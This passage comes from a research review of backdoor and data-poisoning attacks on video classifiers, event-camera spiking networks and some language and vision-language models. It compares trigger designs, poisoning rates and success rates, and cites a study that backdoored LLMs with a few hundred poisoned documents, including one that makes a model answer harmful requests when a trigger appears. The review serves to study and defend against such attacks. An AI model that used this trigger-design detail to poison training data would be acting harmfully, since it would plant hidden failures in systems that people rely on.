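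Frame selection also matters for current language models that answer questions about video, because they read only a small selection of frames. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes samplers that take frames at fixed intervals, filter out near-duplicates or rank frames by relevance to the user's prompt. A static trigger in every frame would reach the model under any of these methods. With relevance ranking, a trigger in a few frames would reach the model only if the user's question happened to favour those frames, so the attacker would have less control than with a sampler that ignores the prompt.

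As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published studies of backdoors in video language models. Research on related models has concentrated on still images and text. For example, *BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a benchmark of attacks that place triggers in the images or prompts given to vision-language models, and most of the earlier attacks reviewed in *Under the Skin* (2026) alter images. Claims about how frame selection affects backdoors in video language models are therefore predictions based on how the samplers work.

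### Reconciling the two studies

The results of Hammoud's and Zhao's groups appear to contradict each other. Both attacked an I3D network on UCF-101, with "applying eye makeup" as the target class and a fixed patch in the frames of the poisoned clips. Hammoud's patch succeeded 99.63% of the time, while the plain patch that Zhao's group tested without perturbations succeeded 0.0% of the time.

The attacks differed mainly in how many clips they altered and how those clips were labelled. Zhao's group altered 30 of the 101 training clips in the target class and left their labels correct. Hammoud's group altered 10% of the training set, roughly 950 clips, and gave them all the target label. Smaller differences, such as patch design and frames per clip (64 for Zhao's group, 32 for Hammoud's), are unlikely to account for such a gap. Grouping the results by label, number of clips and trigger shows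 which combinations are missing.

| Labels | Altered clips | Plain patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 0.0% (Zhao and colleagues) | 61.1% (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Changed | 30 | no result | no result |
| Changed | about 950 | 99.63% (Hammoud and colleagues) | no result |
| Correct | about 950 | impossible on UCF-101 | impossible on UCF-101 |

The optimised patch reached 61.1% without perturbations and 82.2% with them. The last row is impossible because each UCF-101 class has only about 100 training clips.

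The two results are compatible because a plain patch can fail with 30 correctly labelled clips and succeed with 950 relabelled ones. Hammoud and colleagues showed that image triggers can work on video, which undermines the broad claim that they fail there, but not that they work under the conditions Zhao's group chose. They could have tested this with the sine pattern, which Barni, Kallas and Tondi designed in 2019 for attacks that leave labels unchanged, but they used it only with changed labels.

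Evidence from outside ordinary video suggests that the labels matter a great deal. In Zeng and colleagues' test on photographs, the same patch went from almost useless to highly effective when they changed the labels. The nearest equivalent for human movement is in *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition*, where Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) attacked models that receive joint positions over time instead of pixels. Their trigger was a small extra movement, such as bending sideways, added to the recorded action.

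The main dataset in this study, NTU RGB+D, has 56,880 recordings in 60 classes. If the classes are equally large, 30% of one class is 0.5% of the whole dataset, so attacks that poison these shares alter the same number of recordings. Against a transformer model called Hyperformer, the bending trigger succeeded 85.42% of the time with changed labels and 0.5% of the dataset poisoned. With correct labels and 30% of the target class poisoned, it succeeded 64.75% of the time, even though Zheng and colleagues had added perturbations to help it. Poisoning 90% of the class, three times as many recordings, raised this to 77.14%, still below the rate with changed labels.

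Success also depends on how many examples are poisoned. When Zheng and colleagues changed the labels and used nodding as the trigger, success against the same model rose from 14.72% with 0.1% of the dataset poisoned to 98.55% with 5%. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on UCF-101 with their own, nearly invisible trigger. With 1% of the training data poisoned (about 95 clips), the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against one network, while the other networks tested hardly learned the backdoor. With 5%, success exceeded 90% on two networks. Changing the labels therefore does not guarantee success if the trigger is weak and the attacker can alter only a few dozen clips.

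The most informative missing test would put a plain patch on 30 UCF-101 clips and change their labels. If this succeeded, correct labels would be the main reason for the failure Zhao's group observed. If it failed, the number of clips would also matter, and relabelling 100, 300 and 950 clips could show how many are needed. Repeating the series with the optimised patch would show how far a better trigger can make up for fewer clips. Testing larger numbers with correct labels would require a dataset with at least a thousand clips per class.

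Such an experiment would have to keep the network, frame sampling and patch size the same, repeat each training run several times and try several target classes. It should also test every trigger on a clean model as a control. Even then, changing the labels would also change which clips carry the trigger, since relabelled clips come from many classes and correctly labelled ones from a single class. Part of any advantage from relabelling could therefore come from the greater variety of clips.

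The results of Hammoud's group matter most when a user outsources training, while those of Zhao's group matter most when an outsider can only add videos to a dataset.

### The number or the share of poisoned examples

Both groups used UCF-101, so going from 30 to 950 altered clips raises both the number and the share of poisoned examples. It matters which of these determines success when datasets differ in size. If it is the share, an attacker must alter more clips as the dataset grows, but if it is the number, a larger dataset doesn't require more altered clips.

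The best evidence on this question concerns language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a short excerpt of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

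The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The result was similar when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

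In its summary of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. Applying it to video requires further assumptions, because a large language model usually trains on most of its text only once, whereas video classifiers train on the same clips many times. Hammoud and colleagues trained for 40 passes over UCF-101, so the network processed their roughly 950 poisoned clips about 38,000 times in total. The threshold of 250 documents therefore can't be converted into a number of clips.

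The share of altered clips may matter in video. In Zhao's experiments, the image attack's success rate fell sharply from UCF-10 to UCF-101, where the number of altered clips was nearly the same but their share of the dataset was about ten times smaller. This is weak evidence, since the two datasets also differ in other ways. A direct test would keep a fixed set of relabelled clips and gradually add clean clips from the same classes. If attack success stayed level as the dataset grew, the finding for language models would hold for video classifiers too.

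## The case for triggers spread across time

Every trigger Hammoud and colleagues tested is complete within a single frame, even in its dynamic form. Li and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because defences that inspect frames one at a time can find the trigger. They propose spreading it so thinly across the clip that no single frame reveals it and only the sequence of frames activates the backdoor.

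A temporal trigger exists only in the changes between frames or in their order, whereas a dynamic trigger, such as a moving patch, also appears within individual frames. A model that judges each frame separately can therefore still detect the patch but not a temporal trigger. Shuffling the frames removes a trigger that depends on their order but leaves the patch in place. By these two tests, several triggers that researchers describe as temporal are partly image triggers.

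### Flickering brightness and colour

Some systems that recognise people by their faces first check that the camera sees a live person and not a replayed video. Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues (2019), in *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection*, planted a backdoor that makes such a detector accept a replay as live. Their trigger multiplies every pixel of frame j by

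(1 − Δ) + Δ sin(2πωj / F)

where F is the number of frames per second, ω is the number of brightness cycles per second and Δ is the strength. The picture slowly brightens and darkens between its full brightness and a fraction 1 − 2Δ of it.

Average brightness suits this attack because the impostor plays the video on a screen, which the system's camera then films. The camera's angle and the lighting could shift, tilt or blur a patch, but a frame's average brightness hardly depends on where its pixels end up. Earlier research on video watermarks had also shown that slow changes in average brightness survive filming from a screen.

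The luminance attack worked best with changed labels. *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) reports that with correct labels, the attacker had to alter more than half of the live videos and strengthen the flicker until it was very visible. Guo, Tondi and Barni's trigger changes only the blue channel, because the eye is less sensitive to blue than to red or green. They found that a fast flicker is harder to notice than a slow one, and chose a cycle of two frames. In the poisoned training videos, the blue channel alternates between full brightness and 86% of it.

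This fast flicker loses some of the robustness that Bhalerao and colleagues wanted, because the watermarking research was about slow changes. Guo and colleagues add the trigger digitally and leave a physical version to future work.

Guo and colleagues also select which live videos to poison. If a network easily recognises a live face, it can classify the video without learning the trigger, which is a problem for any attack that keeps the correct labels. The attacker trains a substitute detector on the same data and poisons the live videos that it is least confident are live. The attacker can also perturb these videos to hide their real content, as Turner and colleagues did with photographs.

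The training set had 410 live videos and 1,200 replays. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, with 30% of the live class poisoned, which is 123 videos or about 8% of the dataset. The stronger test flicker dims the blue channel to 60% in every other frame.

| Live videos poisoned | LSTM network, same flicker as in training | LSTM network, stronger flicker | I3D, same flicker | I3D, stronger flicker |
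|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.22 | 4.50 | 14.41 | 79.00 |
| Hardest | 52.37 | 78.50 | 92.10 | 99.98 |
| Hardest, perturbed | 63.38 | 98.45 | 94.24 | 99.80 |

The choice of which videos to poison matters more than the perturbation. Selecting them also helped against I3D, although the attacker's substitute model was an LSTM with a quite different structure. The attacker must see all or most of the training data to rank it. With only 10% of the live class poisoned, no version of the attack succeeded more than 6% of the time against the LSTM network.

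Even the strongest flicker rarely fooled a lightly poisoned LSTM network, so the flicker alone probably has little effect on that network. It could still account for some of I3D's high figures, because Guo and colleagues report no test of the trigger on a clean detector.

The attack noticeably lowers accuracy. Both detectors were about 99% accurate when trained on clean data. After the attacker poisoned the hardest 30% of the live videos, accuracy fell to 97.63% for the LSTM detector and to 94.49% for the I3D detector, which made more than five times as many errors as before. The task suits a clean-label attacker because the target class makes up a quarter of the dataset, while a class in UCF-101 makes up about a hundredth.

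It is unclear whether the flicker is a temporal trigger. At the strength used in training, a single frame reveals little, because slightly less blue looks like warmer light. Shuffling the frames would break the alternation, but half of them would still have less blue. A network could learn to respond to that mixture of tints without using their order.

### Hiding a trigger in a clip's frequencies

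Li and colleagues build their trigger by strengthening a few waves that run through the whole clip, whereas the per-frame frequency change strengthens a few waves within a single frame. A Fourier transform rewrites the clip as a sum of such whole-clip waves, with one number, called a component, for each.

Take a single pixel over eight frames, numbered n = 0 to 7, with brightness v_n. Its Fourier components are

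R_k = Σ v_n · e^(−2πikn/8), for k = 0 to 7,

where k is the number of cycles the wave completes in eight frames. Suppose the attacker adds 8 to the component for two cycles, R_2, and 8 to its mirror image R_6, which keeps the result a real number. Transforming back divides by 8 and gives

v_n + 2 cos(πn/2).

The cosine takes the values 1, 0, −1, 0 and then repeats, so the attacker has added +2, 0, −2, 0 to the brightness.

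| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 101 | 101 | 102 | 102 | 101 | 101 |
| Added | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| With trigger | 102 | 100 | 99 | 101 | 104 | 102 | 99 | 101 |

A brightness change of two levels on a scale of 0 to 255 disappears in camera noise, and half the frames don't change at all. No single frame shows the pattern, and if the frames were shuffled, the changes would look like random noise. But a network with filters along the time axis can pick out a regular four-frame cycle.

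The real attack does this in three dimensions, with each wave running across the width and height of the picture as well as through time. The attacker raises several thousand components by the same amount. Li and colleagues then transform the result back into video and round off any invalid pixel values.

The tests covered four 3D networks, two of which, Res(2+1)D and S3D, filter space and time in separate steps. The attacker poisoned 20% of the whole dataset. Each cell gives three percentages: clean accuracy without the backdoor, clean accuracy with it, and the attack success rate. The last dataset consists of 50 signs from Greek sign language.

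| Network | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Sign language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 84.5 → 81.0 / 97.9 | 60.6 → 59.8 / 97.6 | 95.3 → 89.6 / 99.9 |
| Res(2+1)D | 77.4 → 69.9 / 99.4 | 53.6 → 53.0 / 99.6 | 95.6 → 91.1 / 100.0 |
| S3D | 90.6 → 90.3 / 96.9 | 69.3 → 67.5 / 90.4 | 95.4 → 93.8 / 100.0 |
| I3D | 89.0 → 87.5 / 97.3 | 66.6 → 59.0 / 85.0 | 94.2 → 92.2 / 99.5 |

TimeSformer, a transformer trained on poisoned eight-frame clips from UCF-101, had an attack success rate of 97.8% and a clean accuracy of 93.2%. The attack therefore works on several kinds of network, but it lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 percentage points, and a careful user might notice the larger losses.

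The case for the frequency trigger rests on concealment, since it was no stronger than an ordinary patch in these tests. On SlowFast and UCF-101, a static white square succeeded 98.6% of the time and left clean accuracy at 83.5%, both slightly higher than with the frequency trigger. The frequency trigger also needs many altered clips, as its weak results at a 1% poisoning rate showed.

Li and colleagues measured visibility with two standard scores. PSNR, in decibels, is higher when the pixels have changed less, and SSIM is 1 when two pictures have the same structure. Because a small patch leaves most of the frame unchanged, averaging over the whole frame would understate how visible the patch is, so they scored small windows and reported the worst score.

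| Trigger | Worst PSNR | Worst SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Li's Fourier trigger | 41.6 | 0.972 |
| Patch | 36.3 | 0.173 |
| Warping | 34.3 | 0.842 |
| Per-frame frequency change | 47.4 | 0.982 |

The blended image and the sine pattern did worse, with PSNR below 30 and SSIM near 0.5. However, the least visible trigger was the frequency change that Hammoud's group also used, which works on each frame separately. Low visibility therefore comes from working with frequencies and does not require changes across time. This trigger succeeded less often, which Li and colleagues attribute to its gentler changes. PSNR and SSIM compare still images, so they may miss a flicker that a viewer would notice in a moving clip.

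### How much of the trigger is in the timing?

Li and colleagues argue that only a combination of faint patterns in consecutive frames can activate their backdoor, but several details of their method and results cast doubt on this.

One problem is that Li and colleagues don't make clear which temporal frequencies they changed. A clip of 32 frames has 32 temporal components, numbered 0 to 31, but the attack changes numbers 35 to 44, and the appendix repeats these numbers without explaining them. The numbers might wrap around, since a wave sampled at 32 points looks the same at index 35 as at index 3. But Li and colleagues treat higher indices as higher frequencies, even past 50. They might also have padded the clips to a greater length before transforming them, but they describe padding only for videos shorter than the rest. Without knowing what the index means, readers can't tell how fast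 the trigger flickers.

A second difficulty follows from the recipe itself, whatever the index means. The attacker changes the same set of spatial waves at each of the ten temporal frequencies, always by the same amount. Before rounding, the signal added to frame n at position (x, y) therefore splits into two factors:

added signal = c · a(n) · S(x, y)

Here c is a constant, S is the sum of the chosen spatial waves and a(n) is the sum of the ten temporal waves. S is the same in every frame. Because S and a(n) are complex numbers, every altered frame contains a mixture of the same two faint pictures, and only their proportions and strength vary over time. A network could learn to recognise these pictures in individual frames, just as it learns a sine pattern.

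The signal is also spread unevenly across the clip. The ten temporal waves start in step, so they reinforce each other in the first frame. They run at different speeds, so they soon largely cancel out, and they come back into step only at the end of the clip. For a standard Fourier transform over 32 frames, their combined amplitude in frame n is |a(n)| = |sin(10πn/32) / sin(πn/32)|. This puts about 90% of the added energy, the sum of the squared changes, into the first three frames and the last two. Any ten neighbouring frequencies give the same result. If the experiments followed the published description, the trigger was closer to a faint picture in a few frames than to a pattern across the whole clip.

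Li and colleagues also tried a wavelet transform, which describes small blocks of pixels and frames instead of waves across the whole clip. The attack succeeded on at least 99% of triggered UCF-101 clips with every 3D network. But according to the formulas in the appendix, the changes cancel almost everywhere and leave a grid of brighter dots, one pixel in four, in five of the 32 frames, which would make this an image trigger.

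Li and colleagues also found evidence that the backdoor doesn't depend on particular temporal frequencies. They trained four networks with the trigger at one range of temporal frequencies, then tested them with other ranges, keeping the spatial waves the same. Lower frequencies activated the backdoor in all four networks. Success declined at higher frequencies, quickly for SlowFast but hardly at all for Res(2+1)D.

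Li and colleagues call this "collateral damage" and attribute it to rounding, which slightly changes every component and so exposes the network to frequencies the attacker did not choose. Another explanation, compatible with the first, is that the fixed spatial pictures stay the same when the rhythm changes. SlowFast's decline suggests that timing plays some part, at least for that network.

The attack survived when the system kept only 16 of 32 frames, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the network in Li's test also trained on clips cut to 16 frames and could learn whatever pattern remained. Dropping frames can change a temporal trigger's rhythm or erase it. In the small example above, dropping every second frame turns +2, 0, −2, 0 into either +2, −2, +2, −2 or a row of zeros, depending on which frames remain. A stricter test would use one sampling method in training and another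 in the attack. The most direct test would run the backdoored network on triggered clips with their frames shuffled.

### Moving triggers on event cameras

Event cameras offer a cleaner way to study timing, because each pixel records when its brightness rises or falls. Software counts these events over short intervals to produce a series of frames. Researchers often process these recordings with spiking neural networks, in which each neuron accumulates incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. Some of the total carries over from one step to the next, so a signal's timing can matter as much as its strength.

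Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Sneaky Spikes*, tested four triggers on such networks, with an attacker who controls the training:

- a static square of events in the same place in every frame;
- a moving square that shifts by two pixels per frame;
- a "smart" square that moves within the busiest or quietest part of the picture, in the rarest or commonest event type there;
- a "dynamic" trigger, faint noise that a second network generates separately for every recording and every frame.

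The second network in the last attack learns alongside the victim. It receives a recording and produces noise that pushes the victim towards the target class, while a fixed limit keeps the noise faint. The victim learns to classify clean recordings correctly and those with this noise as the target class.

Moving the square did not make it more effective. In matched experiments, the static and moving squares both succeeded 100% of the time on N-MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10-DVS (everyday objects). The static square succeeded more often on a dataset of hand gestures (99.3% versus 95.8%) and on N-Caltech101, which has 101 classes of object (99.4% versus 98.5%). Abad and colleagues suggest that a moving trigger is harder to learn because the network has to find a more complex relation between trigger and label.

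Moving the square did not hide it either. Abad and colleagues asked 25 people to pick the altered recording out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On average, 50.6% found the static square, 73.3% the moving one and 84% the smart one. Only 4% found the generated noise at a low strength, but 96% found it at ten times that strength.

All four triggers are effectively image triggers, because each is complete within a single frame. The moving square is fully present in every frame, and so is the noise, although the noise never repeats. Shuffling the frames would disrupt the square's smooth path but would not remove the square.

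### Changing nothing but the timing

Two studies from 2026 change only the timing of events. *Temporal Poisoning* shifts events in time without adding, deleting or relocating any, so the sum of all frames is unchanged. It has three triggers. One squeezes the whole recording into one of 16 time steps, another pushes all events into the first four, and the third swaps the recording's two halves.

The attacker kept the labels correct and altered 10% of the target class in N-MNIST, which is 592 of the 60,000 training recordings overall. Averaged over three training runs of a convolutional spiking network, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with the squeezed recordings, 69% with the early ones and 22% with the rotated ones. Across three datasets and two network types, at least one trigger reached 100% in five of the six combinations. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points on N-MNIST but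 by more on CIFAR10-DVS.

Squeezing a recording into one step leaves one crowded frame and 15 empty ones, so a model could detect the trigger from a single frame. Squeezing it into four steps has a similar effect. Only rotation leaves each frame unchanged, and it was by far the weakest of the three triggers on N-MNIST.

With changed labels, much subtler changes in timing succeed. Miah, Vu and Bi (2026), in *T-Backdoor*, build every triggered recording from the frames of the original by repeating, skipping or reordering them. They present their attack as the first purely temporal backdoor for spiking networks. With ten frames numbered 0 to 9, their triggers produce sequences such as these:

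| Trigger | Frames shown |
|---|---|
| None | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 |
| Half speed | 0 0 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 |
| 1.2 times normal speed | 0 1 2 3 4 6 7 8 9 9 |
| Delay of one frame | 0 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| One swap | 5 1 2 3 4 0 6 7 8 9 |

When the attacker poisoned 10% of the whole dataset, almost every version succeeded close to 100% of the time on N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101. Even the 1.2-fold speed-up, which skips one frame and repeats another, succeeded 96% to 98% of the time. Clean accuracy usually fell by no more than about three points, although three or more swaps lowered it by four to nine points on N-Caltech101.

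Lower poisoning rates separate the triggers. These are attack success rates on CIFAR10-DVS, in percent:

| Share of whole dataset poisoned | Slowed to a tenth | Delay of one frame | One swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100.0 | 75.7 | 52.2 |
| 2% | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.9 |
| 5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |

The scores in the first column are perfect because the trigger is a frozen picture. At a tenth of normal speed, a ten-frame recording never gets past its first frame. The swap is harder to learn, but it is the best evidence in this literature that a trigger can be purely temporal. The swapped recording contains the same frames as the original, each shown once, so the network can respond only to their order.

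Miah and colleagues also trained one network with several delays, each tied to a different target class. With delays of one to five frames and 20% of the dataset poisoned, the network predicted the intended class more than 99% of the time on all three datasets. It had learned to distinguish the delay lengths, although it could have done so partly from the number of repeated first frames. When they assigned different numbers of swaps to five classes, average success was only between 58% and 68%.

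The entries below show how each trigger in this section does on the two tests. They follow from how each trigger is constructed, and the entry for Li's trigger assumes that the experiments matched the published description.

| Trigger | Each frame judged alone | Frames shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Moving square, generated noise (Abad and colleagues) | remains | remains |
| Fourier trigger (Li and colleagues) | faint pictures remain, mostly in a few frames | faint pictures remain |
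| Blue flicker (Guo and colleagues) | slight tint remains | tint remains in half the frames, rhythm vanishes |
| Events squeezed into one or four steps (*Temporal Poisoning*) | crowded and empty frames remain | crowded and empty frames remain |
| Changed speed, delay (Miah and colleagues) | vanishes | repeated frames remain |
| Swapped frames (Miah and colleagues), rotated recording (*Temporal Poisoning*) | vanishes | vanishes |

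The purely temporal triggers have so far worked in conditions where timing is unusually easy to detect. In N-MNIST and N-Caltech101, an event camera moved along the same short path in front of still pictures, so every recording has nearly the same timing and a one-frame delay stands out. In ordinary video, the action can start at any moment and people move at different speeds. A video classifier may also start its clip at a random point, which would make a small delay meaningless. Swapped frames might still stand out as a jump backwards, but a network would have to distinguish them from cuts and camera shake.

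The commands that users send to interactive video generators, which produce a scene and move through it as the user directs, also have precise timing. In *BadAction* (2026), the trigger is a short, fixed sequence of movement commands. The attacker inserts the sequence into training examples and freezes every video frame that follows it, then fine-tunes the generator on these examples together with normal ones. The resulting model follows commands as usual until the sequence occurs, and then the picture stops moving. The sequence reaches the model without camera noise, unlike a flicker in a filmed scene.

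## Whether natural video content can serve as a trigger

A viewer who notices a patch or a flicker may suspect tampering, but a stutter or a passing cyclist attracts little attention. Researchers call such triggers natural, a word that can cover three different claims:

- The trigger looks like an ordinary fault. Hammoud and colleagues test this with artificial lag, compression faults and motion blur.
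- The trigger is a real object or movement that a camera can record. Zheng and colleagues test this with body movements, and Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, with objects that people wear.
- The trigger already occurs in footage that nobody has altered. There appears to be no published test of this claim on video.

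An attacker who can edit a file before the system receives it can use a plausible-looking video fault as the trigger, but one who can only walk past the camera needs a real object or movement. If the trigger also occurs in ordinary footage, the backdoor will sometimes activate without the attacker, and the user may notice.

### Lag, compression faults and blur

Hammoud and colleagues made all three faults by editing clips. The lag imitates a stuttering video, the compression fault a damaged file, and the blur a moving camera. According to their supplement, the blur and the compression fault affect five frames of each poisoned clip, while the lag affects two frames on UCF-101 and three on the other datasets. The supplement does not give the strength of the blur or the compression, so readers can't judge how closely these two edits resemble genuine faults.

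The other conditions are the same as in the group's tests of image triggers, with changed labels, 10% of the whole dataset poisoned and an I3D network. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in percent.

| Dataset | No trigger | Frame lag | Compression fault | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 93.95 / – | 92.94 / 97.20 | 94.26 / 99.87 | 93.97 / 99.92 |
| HMDB-51 | 69.59 / – | 68.04 / 98.76 | 69.22 / 99.22 | 68.17 / 97.52 |
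| Kinetics-Sounds | 81.41 / – | 82.51 / 98.19 | 81.74 / 98.51 | 82.19 / 99.22 |

The faults also worked on UCF-101 against SlowFast and TSM, with success rates between 97.96% and 99.97%. Clean accuracy stayed within about 0.3 points of the unattacked models'.

These are strong results for such brief triggers. Blur in five frames succeeded slightly more often than a static patch in eight frames (99.58%), and far more often than a static frequency change in eight frames (3.75%). The faults also evaded some defences that detect a patch. Hammoud and colleagues state that the faults look completely natural to a person, but they report no test of this with viewers.

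### Movements as triggers

Zheng's group attacked models that work from joint positions, so a trigger has to be a movement that a body can make. The group used nodding, bending sideways and crossing the hands in front, and added these movements to existing recordings by simulation.

To add a sideways bend to the spine, the attacker keeps its base fixed and chooses a new position for its middle. An algorithm finds the joint angles that produce this position. The attacker then spreads the change in angle evenly over the frames and recalculates the position of every joint further along the body. Bone lengths stay the same, so the arms and head move with the spine while the person continues the original action. The attacker randomly varies the size and duration of each bend because real people will not perform the movement identically.

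Zheng and colleagues then recorded real people performing the trigger movements in front of a Kinect V2, a depth camera that tracks joints. The table compares attack success rates (in percent) for these recordings and for simulated triggers on NTU RGB+D, when the trigger is bending sideways and the labels are changed.

| Model | 1% of dataset poisoned: simulated / real | 2% poisoned: simulated / real |
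|---|---|---|
| Hyperformer | 88.37 / 81.62 | 92.88 / 91.72 |
| CTR-GCN | 85.67 / 69.83 | 89.91 / 88.73 |
| INFO-GCN | 92.49 / 77.81 | 99.20 / 90.02 |

Real movements were less effective triggers than simulated ones, but using more poisoned examples greatly reduced the difference. Real movement can therefore activate a backdoor trained entirely on simulated movement.

Some movements work better as triggers than others. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, models trained with 2% poisoning recognised the real trigger more than 85% of the time in 14 of the 27 combinations of movement, model and dataset, including all nine with bending but none with nodding. Real nods succeeded between 50% and 80% of the time, perhaps because a nod moves so little of the body. The highest of those figures may overstate the backdoor's effect, because it comes from PKU-MMD, where the target class was "bow", and a model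 could mistake a nod for a bow without any backdoor.

### Objects as triggers

Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects: sunglasses, a bandana, earrings, white tape, coloured dot stickers and two temporary tattoos. They relabelled the photos showing one of these objects as a chosen person and added them to a face recogniser's training data. The relabelled photos made up 25% of all the training photos, a much larger share than in most of the video experiments.

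On the VGG16 network, attacks using six of the seven objects succeeded at least 98% of the time, and clean accuracy was at least 98%. Attacks using earrings succeeded 69% of the time and reduced clean accuracy to 92%. On two other networks, the dots and tattoos still worked, but clean accuracy fell from 99% or 100% without a backdoor to between 90% and 93%. The clean test set had only about 107 photos, so a difference of one or two points means little.

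Earrings failed as triggers because of where people wear them. When the researchers digitally moved them to the middle of the face, attack success rose to 99%. Moving the sunglasses to the neck lowered their success from 99% to 81%. A face recogniser learns to rely on the centre of the face, so objects elsewhere have less influence. A trigger object in a video may likewise be less effective if it is far from the action that the classifier has learned to follow.

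Wenger's group also trained models on photos with sunglasses or a bandana added digitally. Real sunglasses and bandanas activated these backdoors about as well as the digital ones. In a small test, the researchers filmed volunteers with a phone in new surroundings, extracted still images of their faces and gave these to a model with a bandana backdoor. The attack succeeded 95% of the time. The model judged each still separately, so the test used filmed input but not a video model.

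The same is true of most tests with filmed objects. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) uses a T-shirt bought online to hide its wearer from an object detector, which examines one frame at a time. The attack reached success rates of up to 100% indoors, outdoors and in crowds. When the attacker supplied only a pretrained model for the victim to build on, the average success rate was 78% against one detector, CenterNet. *TransCAB* (2022) uses a T-shirt trigger without false annotations and comes with a dataset of about 11,350 frames. It criticises earlier work on physical attacks for not measuring success on real-world video.

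This criticism also applies to some newer attacks on models that do use several frames. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* uses a generated leaf, traffic cone or baseball in the lower left of every frame as the trigger. The attacker trains the model to outline nothing when the trigger is present. With 5% poisoning, this succeeded in 91.3% to 93.7% of frames when the user marked the object to outline with a single point. On clean video, the overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones fell from 0.642 to between 0.550 and 0.570, but a plain patch reduced it by almost the same amount.

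The delivery rider in *BadDreamer* was also inserted digitally. With 5% of the training windows poisoned, the driving model erased the rider from all four predicted frames in 92.5% of tests, compared with 18.8% for a clean model. When the tests also included clips with the rider in only some of the observed frames, the rate was 78.4%. Wenger's results with pasted accessories make it plausible that a real rider would also trigger the backdoor, but a moving rider seen from a car is harder to imitate than sunglasses on a face.

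Two other attacks come closer to real use. *FlowHijack* (2026) targets robots that act on camera images and instructions, and uses the state of an ordinary object in the robot's surroundings as a trigger. It tests the attack in simulation and on a real robot arm. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) tests a driving model on real photographs of a traffic cone, a football and a red balloon. The cone and the football have only 25 photographs each, so one photograph changes that object's success rate by four percentage points.

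Ordinary objects don't always make strong triggers. *ConSeg* (2025), a study of image segmentation, attributes the low success of earlier natural triggers to their weak signal. An object that blends into the scene is harder for the network to learn as a trigger.

### When the trigger occurs by accident

The main objection to natural triggers is that they will activate the backdoor when no attacker is present. The cost depends on how often this happens. Let q be the share of ordinary clips that contain something like the trigger and do not belong to the target class. Let a be the share of those clips on which the backdoor activates, and c the share that the model would otherwise have classified correctly. Clean accuracy then falls by about

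q × a × c

If 2% of clips contain blur similar to the trigger, the backdoor activates on nearly all of them, and the model is normally 94% accurate, accuracy falls by about 1.9 percentage points. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves that if a model changes its answer only when the trigger is present, the added error can't exceed the fraction of inputs that contain the trigger, which is 2% here. The proof is for molecule classifiers, but it uses no chemistry and applies equally to video.

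The measured changes are mostly smaller than this. On UCF-101, frame lag lowered clean accuracy from 93.95% to 92.94%, which is about 38 more errors in some 3,800 test clips. Blur and the compression fault caused no loss there. On Kinetics-Sounds, clean accuracy rose with all three faults. On HMDB-51, it fell by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

Accidental activation could explain the losses, but image triggers that don't occur in genuine footage caused similar losses, such as 0.7 to 1.8 points on UCF-101 with a single triggered frame. The losses with the lag may therefore come from its short duration or from ordinary variation between training runs.

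A user who checked each class separately would notice accidental activations of the backdoor much sooner than one who checked only overall accuracy. UCF-101 has about 38 test clips in each class. If the backdoor activated on 2% of the clips from other classes, overall accuracy would fall by about two points, but about 75 clips would wrongly receive the target label, "applying eye makeup". Two out of three clips with that label would then be wrong. Hammoud and colleagues do not report how many of their models' errors went to the target class.

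### How often lookalikes activate a backdoor

Wenger's group measured accidental activation directly. They photographed the volunteers with 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and headbands. For models with a bandana backdoor, more than half of these accessories activated it over 50% of the time. For models with a sunglasses backdoor, the average was 20%. Of 15 other pairs of sunglasses, only one ever activated the sunglasses backdoor.

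The difference came from the clean training photos. Three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses, so the network had correctly labelled examples of something similar to the trigger. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time. Adding correctly labelled photos of people in five other bandanas greatly reduced false activations of the bandana backdoor but did not eliminate them.

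An attacker can make a trigger more specific by including correctly labeled lookalikes in the training data, but can't anticipate every similar object. A physical trigger that is too specific can also fail, because lighting, distance and angle change from one recording to the next. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that a backdoor which tolerates variations in its trigger also activates on more inputs.

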